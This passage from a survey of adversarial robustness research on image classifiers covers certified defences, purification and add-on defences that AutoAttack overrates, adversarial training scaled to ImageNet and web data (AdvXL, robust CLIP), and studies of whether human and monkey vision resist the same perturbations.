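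In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best 2021 network of this kind had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at a radius of 0.14. Their own network reached 73.2% with the original training images and 79.2% when they added generated images without enlarging it. They also saw robust overfitting when they trained only on the original images, as larger networks had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. Certified training therefore seems to depend on more and better images for much the same reason as adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

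### Certified accuracy under the L-infinity norm

Smoothing is poorly suited to the main leaderboard's L-infinity budget. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so an L2 guarantee covers all such changes only if its radius is at least that large. Even at the smaller radius of 1.0, every method in the table above certifies fewer than 40% of images.

Interval bound propagation handles L-infinity changes directly. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then calculates a range for each unit in the network, layer by layer. The ranges quickly become too wide because the method tracks each unit separately. If two units always produce the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method calculates a range of −1 to 1. A network therefore has to learn weights that keep the ranges narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

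RobustBench includes one 2020 network certified against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz-based networks have since held the record for certified accuracy at this perturbation size.

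Newer training methods with interval bounds also use adversarial training, because interval bounds alone reduce accuracy too much and adversarial training alone produces networks that are hard to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a network adversarially. They then train a second network on attacked images to match the first network's predictions on the clean versions, while keeping the second network's interval bounds narrow.

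At the L2 budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained network has 84.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024, *MeanSparse*). That is about 19 points above the 65.5% certified with a diffusion denoiser. The true gap may be smaller, because AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and certification gives a lower bound. Certified methods have improved steadily but have not matched adversarial training at either of the leaderboard's budgets.

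Certificates can also be wrong if the software that issues them has errors. Brau and colleagues describe a model that a published program certified as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance. Some programs estimate the Lipschitz constant with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the guaranteed radius too large.

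### Cleaning the image without a guarantee

In 2022 Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure first adds enough noise to mask the attacker's change while leaving the object recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, ideally along with the attacker's change. DiffPure resembles denoised smoothing but omits the vote over many noisy copies that smoothing needs for its guarantee.

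DiffPure's reported robust accuracy at 8/255 was 71.29%, nearly five points above the leaderboard record at the time. RobustBench excludes randomized defences, so its organisers never confirmed the figure.

Purification is hard to test because attacking it properly requires computing gradients through every denoising step and accounting for noise that differs each time. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that Kassis and colleagues found errors in how earlier evaluations had done this. When they used correct gradients and enough random runs in their 2025 evaluation, the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second group independently confirmed the result using an evaluation method called DiffHammer.

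Testing a randomised defence only once on each image can hide much of its weakness. If the defence misclassifies an attacked image on 10% of its random runs, that image will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

### MeanSparse and the neural ODE

Other defences add a component to a network that is already adversarially trained. MeanSparse acts on the values passing between layers. For each channel, a group of values that respond to the same pattern, it calculates the mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the cutoff is a quarter of a standard deviation, every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2, so an attacker gains nothing by moving a value from 1.9 to 2.1. Amini and colleagues reasoned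 that such common values carry little information about the class, so removing their variation would hurt attackers more than users.

The operator also makes the network's response flat inside each band, which gives gradient attacks less information to use. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients, but argued that it still helped because it also improved results against attacks that use no gradients, and because their own adaptive attack lowered the score only slightly.

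A neural ODE changes an image's features continuously according to a learned equation. A 2021 defence trained this equation to make features settle into stable states, in the hope that an image and a slightly altered copy would settle into the same one. Its developers added this component to that year's record-holding network.

RobustBench lists lower scores for these defences after stronger tests. The new attacks on MeanSparse were designed to account for its added operator, and the test of the neural ODE included adversarial images generated using the network without its added component.

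| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 record network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

In all three cases the apparent improvement disappeared and robust accuracy ended up between 0.6 and 2.4 points below that of the original network, so the components probably gave no real protection. Amini and colleagues also reported raising the L2 record from 84.97% to 87.28%, but the same operator produced that gain, so 84.97% is the safer figure.

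### Oscillating neurons in 2026

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a network without adversarial examples. They built it from units that behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit is a rotating arrow that its neighbours pull towards their own directions, which might correct a small disturbance in any one unit. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered version of an image from another.

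They reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 86.81% clean accuracy. This would beat the leaderboard record by almost three points, with about 1/358 of the training computation. Because the network starts from random states, they tested it with the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences. This version uses two gradient attacks and averages each gradient over 20 runs.

A much simpler attack reduced accuracy further, to 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested their network on them. As with thermometer encoding, an attack with full knowledge of the network did worse than one without it, so the randomized AutoAttack must have missed many adversarial examples. The true robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, which is already below the leaderboard record, and combining both attacks would probably lower it further. Habibi and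 colleagues acknowledged that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce the figure.

They also tested the same network without the prediction stage. Adding that stage raised accuracy under the randomized AutoAttack by 11.65 points, from 64.98%, but raised accuracy on the images made for ResNet-50 by only 3.5 points, from 67.05%. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from gradients that are harder for the attack to use.

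The result is also fragile. Giving each arrow four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two runs listed with identical settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The developers ran all the published tests themselves. A version without randomness scored about the same, 76.81%, so they could test it with the standard AutoAttack and submit it to the leaderboard. Even 70% robust accuracy without adversarial training would be remarkable if further testing confirmed it.

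### When AutoAttack overstates progress

AutoAttack remains reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, only five have a best-known score more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. These five are the three networks in the table above, plus k-Winners-Take-All and MixedNUTS, the mixture designed to improve clean accuracy, and all of them contain unusual components that interfere with gradients. The largest gap among the other 93 is 0.13 points, although researchers may not have tried equally hard to break all of them.

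The few errors matter because they occur at the top of the ranking. If AutoAttack alone had determined the record, it would have jumped to 71.28% in 2021, stayed there through 2023 and reached 75.28% in 2024. The real improvement in 2023, from better generated images, would not have set a record.

Small errors also matter more now than they did before 2020. An overestimate of two points is small compared with the gains of 2019 and 2020, which were 15 and 6 points, but it is almost as large as the entire gain of 2024. A fixed test can influence which designs researchers choose. Amini and colleagues picked the width of MeanSparse's band by comparing several widths against APGD-CE, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, so some of their gain may come from fitting the test. A high AutoAttack score for a new kind of defence is best treated as a reason to design an attack specific to that defence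 before accepting the score as a record.

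## 2020–2026: adversarial training on ImageNet and web-scale data

The plateau described so far is mostly on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 tiny training images are very few by current standards. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) complained that research on adversarial training had stayed with small networks and low-resolution images while the rest of computer vision moved on to billions of images. If this is why progress slowed, robust accuracy should have kept rising where researchers used larger images, larger networks and more data. On ImageNet, it rose from 38.14% in 2020 to 71.0% in 2024.

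### Why ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable

The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and this greatly affects accuracy under attack. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested both budgets on a robust model that answers questions about pictures. The model answered 74.8% of questions correctly without an attack, 59.6% at 4/255 and 41.1% at 8/255. An image classifier may lose more or less accuracy, but ImageNet scores would surely be much lower at 8/255.

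Other differences make ImageNet harder. It has 1,000 classes instead of ten. Networks usually process its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture. An attack that changes every value by 4 levels has an L2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a full-strength attack on CIFAR-10. However, a larger photograph also shows the object in more detail. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) concluded that results on low-resolution datasets like CIFAR-10 do not carry over directly to higher resolutions. The rates at which the two records rose are therefore safer to compare than the records themselves.

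ImageNet scores are also noisier. RobustBench uses 5,000 test images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and some researchers use only 1,000. For example, the Swin-L network has 59.6% robust accuracy on RobustBench's images but 62.3% on a different sample of 1,000 used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

### From ResNet-50 to Swin-L

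Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made networks robust to one-step attacks. For several years most later work used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, or close relatives. Salman and colleagues held the 2020 record with a version that had wider layers. It was still the top ImageNet entry compared in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Progress on ImageNet thus also stalled for a time, but few people seem to have been working on it, since Bunzel's copy of the leaderboard has no ImageNet entry from 2021.

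The table shows how quickly scores rose once researchers tried newer designs. All the figures are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2020 | 69 million | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| RobArch-L | 2023 | 104 million | 73.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2023 | 87 million | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 2023 | 198 million | 77.0% | 57.7% |
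| Swin-L | 2023 | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | 2024 | 632 million | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 2024 | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained the ConvNeXt-L in the table. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet without attacks, varied the training images heavily and trained for longer. Many modern networks cut the image into patches and shrink it sharply in a single first layer. Singh et al. replaced this layer with a "ConvStem", which shrinks the image gradually over several layers. This change raised the robust accuracy of a small vision transformer from 44.0% to 48.1%.

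Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) set the leaderboard record of 59.56% with Swin-L, a transformer that compares image patches within small windows. They trained it for 300 passes through ImageNet against a three-step attack. On Reznik and colleagues' 1,000 images, it scored 62.3%, compared with 42.2% for a ResNet-101 from the same project. The new architecture accounts for only part of that difference, because Swin-L also had more than four times as many parameters, longer training and stronger augmentation.

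### AdvXL's two-stage recipe

All the networks up to Swin-L learned robustness from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to use about a thousand times as many, so they needed a method that required less computation. Their system, AdvXL, first trains a network for a long time on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks.

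By default, the long stage uses 112-by-112-pixel images and one PGD step, while the short stage uses 224-by-224-pixel images and three PGD steps. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides the smaller image into 49 patches instead of 196, so it needs about a quarter of the computation. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this design by training a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with different ways of saving computation in the long stage. All the networks in the table also went through the short stage.

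| Pictures in the long stage | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 × 160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 × 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 × 96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 × 224, one block of patches kept | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224 × 224, three-quarters of patches removed at random | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

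Shrinking the pictures to 112 pixels cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Removing patches saved as much computation but lowered robust accuracy more, probably because a shrunken picture still shows the whole object.

Using three attack steps in the long stage instead of one doubled the computation without improving the result. Without the short stage, however, the network trained on 112-pixel pictures had only 39.3% accuracy against PGD. Using one attack step in both stages gave 50.6%, with no sign of the catastrophic overfitting seen on CIFAR-10.

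### Learning from captions

Pictures from the web come with captions instead of class labels. To use them, AdvXL borrows from CLIP, a system that has one network for images and another for text and trains them to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. AdvXL keeps a ready-made text network fixed and trains only the image network. For picture i in a batch, the main part of the loss is

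$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here s_ij is the similarity between attacked picture i and caption j, and τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose there are three captions, τ is 0.1, and a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other two. The loss is 0.24. If an attacker lowers the 0.3 to 0.1, the picture matches all three captions equally and the loss rises to 1.10. Training then adjusts the image network to restore the match.

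### What more data and larger networks added

| Network | Training images | Relative computation | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16, longer training | plus ImageNet-21K | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | plus ImageNet-21K | 16 | 60.5% |
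| ViT-L/16, longer training | plus 400 million web images | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | plus 1.3 billion web images | 77 | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added 0.2 points for three times the computation, but with ImageNet-21K it added 2.2 points. More varied data helped even when the network trained on the same total number of images, raising ViT-L from 54.7% to 56.1%. A group that enlarged its network but still trained on ImageNet alone could therefore easily have concluded that making networks larger no longer helped.

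From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in computation. The CIFAR-10 scaling law predicts a gain of fewer than 3 points from using ten times the computation behind that benchmark's record. Besides more computation, the ImageNet runs gained hundreds of millions of real photographs, far more than CIFAR-10 researchers could find.

The network with 71.0% robust accuracy was not trained with the default recipe. It was first trained with two-step attacks on 5.12 billion pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, a total that counts each web image about four times, and then on 38.4 million pictures at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Wang, Li and colleagues put the computation at about 12 times that of Swin-L, and estimated that training at full size with strong attacks throughout would have taken another 20 times as much. The run took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations,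 only about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 record when both are counted in the same way.

Some of AdvXL's 11.4-point gain over Swin-L may come from its higher resolution. Singh and colleagues found that simply testing a network on larger images made it more robust, even though the attacker has more pixels to change. Increasing the image size from 224 to 320 pixels raised their ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4%. If resolution helped AdvXL by a similar amount, most of its gain would have to come from data, network size and longer training.

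### Attacks of a kind it had not trained on

AdvXL trained only against L-infinity attacks, but its largest network was also more robust to other attacks than earlier networks trained only against L-infinity attacks. At an L2 budget of 2, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an L1 budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels white. The network's robust accuracy at that budget was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

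Resolution probably explains more of these gains, because a fixed L2 or L1 budget is weaker when spread over a larger image. Testing ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its L2 accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2% and its L1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%, without further training. But the earlier best figures come from that 320-pixel test, so resolution cannot be the main reason for AdvXL's advantage of about 13 points.

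### More data without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether large datasets make ordinary networks robust. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the picture, added objects, blurred or otherwise corrupted the image, or used drawings and other artistic versions of the class. The attacker had no access to the network and could make changes of any size.

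Larger models usually train on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data quantity. Ten times more parameters lowered the attacks' success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and ten times more training data lowered it by 0.46. Before the separation, the figures were 13.4 and 3.2. At 0.46 points per tenfold increase, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by only about 2 points. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and the attacks succeeded against it 10.3% of the time.

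These results are weak evidence about robustness to small Lp changes, since Zimmerli and colleagues used no gradient-based attacks. Ordinary training fails against such attacks at every scale tested so far. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, had 0% accuracy at 4/255 on all 15 datasets on which Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked it. AdvXL's gains therefore depended on combining web-scale data with adversarial training.

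### Robust vision-language models

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on the same web collection. ΔCLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels and classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. Earlier robust versions of CLIP, such as TeCoA and FARE, were made by briefly training the ordinary model adversarially on ImageNet. The table compares these models at 4/255, using 1,000 images per dataset and two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

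| Test set | ΔCLIP, clean accuracy | ΔCLIP, under attack | Best earlier robust CLIP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 91.7% | 88.0% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 68.0% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 37.8% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is about as robust as Swin-L, which trained on that dataset directly. On CIFAR-10, ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack is 68.0%, lower than the record network's 73.71%, even though the record network faced attacks twice as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ΔCLIP was not trained specifically on such small images, but it suggests that training on a billion web images is not enough by itself to solve CIFAR-10.

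Robustness also seems hard to add late. When Wang, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a question-answering model built on ordinary CLIP, it broke down completely. The same training made the model more robust when it was built on ΔCLIP. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, independently found that such training made a model built on ordinary CLIP worse on both clean and attacked images. They also reused AdvXL's networks, as *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had done, and found that the networks' robustness carried over to other datasets much better than that of networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet.

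### Missing from the leaderboard

AdvXL does not appear to be on RobustBench. In Bunzel's July 2026 copy, the best of the 30 ImageNet entries scores 62.12%, almost nine points below AdvXL. That entry is Swin-L with MeanSparse, the added component whose apparent gains on CIFAR-10 disappeared under stronger attacks. Without MeanSparse, the ImageNet leaderboard would show no progress since 2023. Only one of the 30 entries used additional training data, so the list hardly covers web-scale training.

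The leaderboard's organisers have therefore not confirmed the 71.0%. Wang, Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, following RobustBench's procedure, and they used a standard form of adversarial training, which gives little reason to suspect gradient masking. The omission has affected later research. The strongest of the high-performing robust networks that Reznik and colleagues chose for their 2026 study was Swin-L, and they took 17 others from the leaderboard. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would miss most of the progress on ImageNet after 2023.

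Even a complete leaderboard would not measure robustness on photographs in general. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 11 of the leaderboard's top ImageNet networks on a million web pictures and found that the results differed significantly from those on ImageNet's own test images.

### Few groups have tried

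Between 2020 and 2024, the share of ImageNet images that attackers could make classifiers mislabel fell from 62% to 29%, or about 17% a year, compared with about 6% a year on CIFAR-10. This supports the view that the slowdown is partly due to CIFAR-10 itself, although ImageNet classifiers started out much less robust and had more easy improvements left.

No score above 71.0% seems to have appeared since 2024, but that is weak evidence of a new plateau. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no saturation in their longest runs, and hardly anyone has attempted a larger one. *Double Visual Defense* came from an overlapping team, and Malik and colleagues started from networks that AdvXL had already trained. Others still use the approach that needs less compute. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for example, trains ordinary CLIP adversarially on ImageNet, mostly against changes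 of 1/255. The compute required is a likely reason, since Wang, Li and colleagues describe training at the larger scale as taking thousands of chip-days.

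## 2018–2026: whether human vision withstands the same perturbations

On RobustBench, an answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the image's original label. This is fair only if no change within the budget alters what a person sees. If people also misread some attacked images, part of the missing accuracy comes from faulty labels, and no network should be expected to recover it. Since 2018, psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have tested how people respond to attacked images.

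### Brief glimpses and slight preferences

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. The viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the attack more likely to work on people, Elsayed and colleagues optimised each change to a photograph against ten networks and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. They changed colour values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is four times the CIFAR-10 limit and eight times the ImageNet limit.

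Large perturbations could cause errors simply by degrading the image. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the object. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked images than on the controls. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane altered towards "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance.

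The effect was small even under these conditions. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, an overlapping team, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), found that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. When viewers had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The team acknowledged that part of the difference might come from changes that hide important parts of the animal.

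They then ran three experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and had to answer a question such as which looked more like a cat. Their choices leaned towards the networks' answer by about 4 percentage points in one experiment and 6 in the other two, and the bias grew with the size of the change. Because both versions show the same object, participants could not use the object to choose between them, so even a very faint influence was measurable. But someone who finds one of two pictures of a vase slightly more cat-like will still call both vases. The experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but give little reason to think that these patterns often change how people classify an image.

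### Guessing what a network sees

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some odd pictures and asked them to guess the label, with no time limit. Most experiments had 200 participants. In the first experiment, the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently called a bagel or a pinwheel, for example, and people picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

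Zhou and Firestone reported that, with 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that this result required little agreement. Random guessing would match about one of the 48 pictures, so two matches counted as above chance. The average participant matched about five, or 10%. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all fitted the picture's obvious colours and shapes, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People seem to have used these features to rule out unlikely labels.

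Neither result is very informative about the benchmark, because the pictures were mostly meaningless patterns, digits with visibly altered pixels, or photographs with a noisy patch in one corner. In an earlier version of the paper (2018), Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could identify the network's answer when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel.

### Attacking single neurons in a monkey

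An attack normally needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain, so Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked a model of the neurons instead. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the responses. Over six days, they repeatedly attacked the model, showed the monkey the resulting images and refitted the model to the new recordings. For the smallest image changes, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The final model was still imperfect, so the measurements are a lower limit on the neurons' sensitivity.

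Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity as the largest change in a site's response, divided by how much that response normally varies between pictures. By this measure, the monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. A perturbation with an L2 length of about 2.5 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. Perturbations with a length of 10 raised the average response to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories.

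Some of the changes that affected neurons were practically invisible. Fifty people compared pairs of pictures and said whether they were identical. For changes with a length of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Even so, the experiment does not show that the monkey would have mistaken one object for another. Each attack targeted a single site, but recognition draws on many neurons, and their errors may cancel out. Guo and colleagues suggested that later processing might correct such errors, or that primate vision might be less robust than it seems.

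### Perturbations made from robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked online participants to assign each photograph they saw to one of nine animal categories, such as dog, frog or crab. Gaziv and colleagues had altered the photographs by running PGD on four ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of different strengths.

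At an L2 norm of 30, perturbations computed from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those computed from one of the robust networks led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same L2 limit, did not have this effect. Results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing is unlikely to explain them, although no one had unlimited viewing time.

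The people were still harder to fool than the networks. The changes had to be about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in a second robust network trained the same way. The comparison is reasonably fair because Gaziv and colleagues had not optimised the images against either the people or the second network.

The table puts the experiments on a common scale. For L2 budgets, it shows how much each colour value would change if an attacker spread the budget evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture. For comparison, the leaderboard allows changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

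| Experiment | Participants | Viewing time | Change in levels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | 63–71 ms | 32 | 29 of 35 people less accurate on cats and dogs |
| Guo and colleagues | 21 sites in one monkey | 100 ms | 0.7–6.6 | neurons about as sensitive as units in robust networks |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 389–396 people per experiment | unlimited | 2–16 | choices biased by 4 to 6 points |
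| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | 200 ms | up to 20 | 90% of answers changed at the largest budget |

Gaziv and colleagues' largest effects came from changes about five times the ImageNet budget. People began to choose the target category in more than 10% of trials once the changes reached a length of about 9, while the ImageNet leaderboard allows at most 6.1. The ImageNet labels are therefore probably still mostly right after an attack. The CIFAR-10 labels are more doubtful, because the budget is twice as large and the pictures contain far less detail.

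### When the correct answer changes

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when a change to the picture should have changed it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied these cases in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and called them invariance adversarial examples. For example, an attacker makes a small change that turns a 3 into a 5 for any human reader, but the network still outputs "3".

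Training a network to give one answer throughout an Lp ball, the set of all changes within the budget, can make it miss changes that alter the correct label. Suppose that redrawing one stroke, a change of size 2, turns a certain 3 into a 5, while brightening the background, a change of size 4, leaves it a 3. If the network's answer is constant only for changes up to size 1, it may misclassify the brightened 3, but if its answer is constant up to size 4, it will still call the new 5 a "3". No single budget prevents both errors, because the change that alters the digit is smaller under the norm than the one that doesn't.

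A distance measure that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would solve this. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by comparing each new picture with one labelled example per class.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the conflict on MNIST, where researchers commonly allow much larger perturbations. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the image to resemble it more closely. They also made some changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

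| L-infinity budget on MNIST | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (about 77 levels) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102 levels) | 37% | 88% |

One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was sound, since the network did keep its answers, but the alterations had made many of those answers wrong. Requiring the network to keep its answers makes no sense at a limit of 0.5, because an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

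Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict to appear on harder datasets once networks became robust enough. In their ImageNet example, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple.

### The 727 invalid images

Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid adversarial images on CIFAR-10, meaning attacked images within the budget that a person would no longer recognise as their labelled class. AutoAttack had fooled their record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Over several days, three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, served as a fourth rater. The three people then classified the clean versions.

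All three did worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, by 25% on average. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the correct class, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the rest were too unclear to identify.

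An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels cannot turn a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse into any of the dataset's photographs of dogs, because the classes are too far apart. But the pictures are so small that slight changes to edges and texture can still make the horse look like a dog.

The estimate of human accuracy assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the attack failed. The average person got about 1,675 of the other 2,629 right, so the estimate is 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273 and raises both scores.

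| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 7,371 correct: 73.71% | 7,371 of 9,273: 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's on the rest | 7,371 + 1,675 = 9,046: 90.46% | 7,371 + 1,574 = 8,945 of 9,273: 96.46% |

The 90.46% does not measure human robustness, because AutoAttack used the network's gradients to optimise the images against the network, not against the three people. Networks also do much better on images optimised against other networks than on images optimised against them directly. The same calculation would give GPT-4 a score of 85.31%, and Bartoldson and colleagues warn against concluding from this that it is more robust than their network. An attack designed for a particular person might succeed far more often.

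For the same reason, the match between this figure and the 90% ceiling in their scaling laws supports the ceiling less than it seems to. The ceiling is a forecast for networks under direct attack, while the human figure comes from images that weren't designed to fool people.

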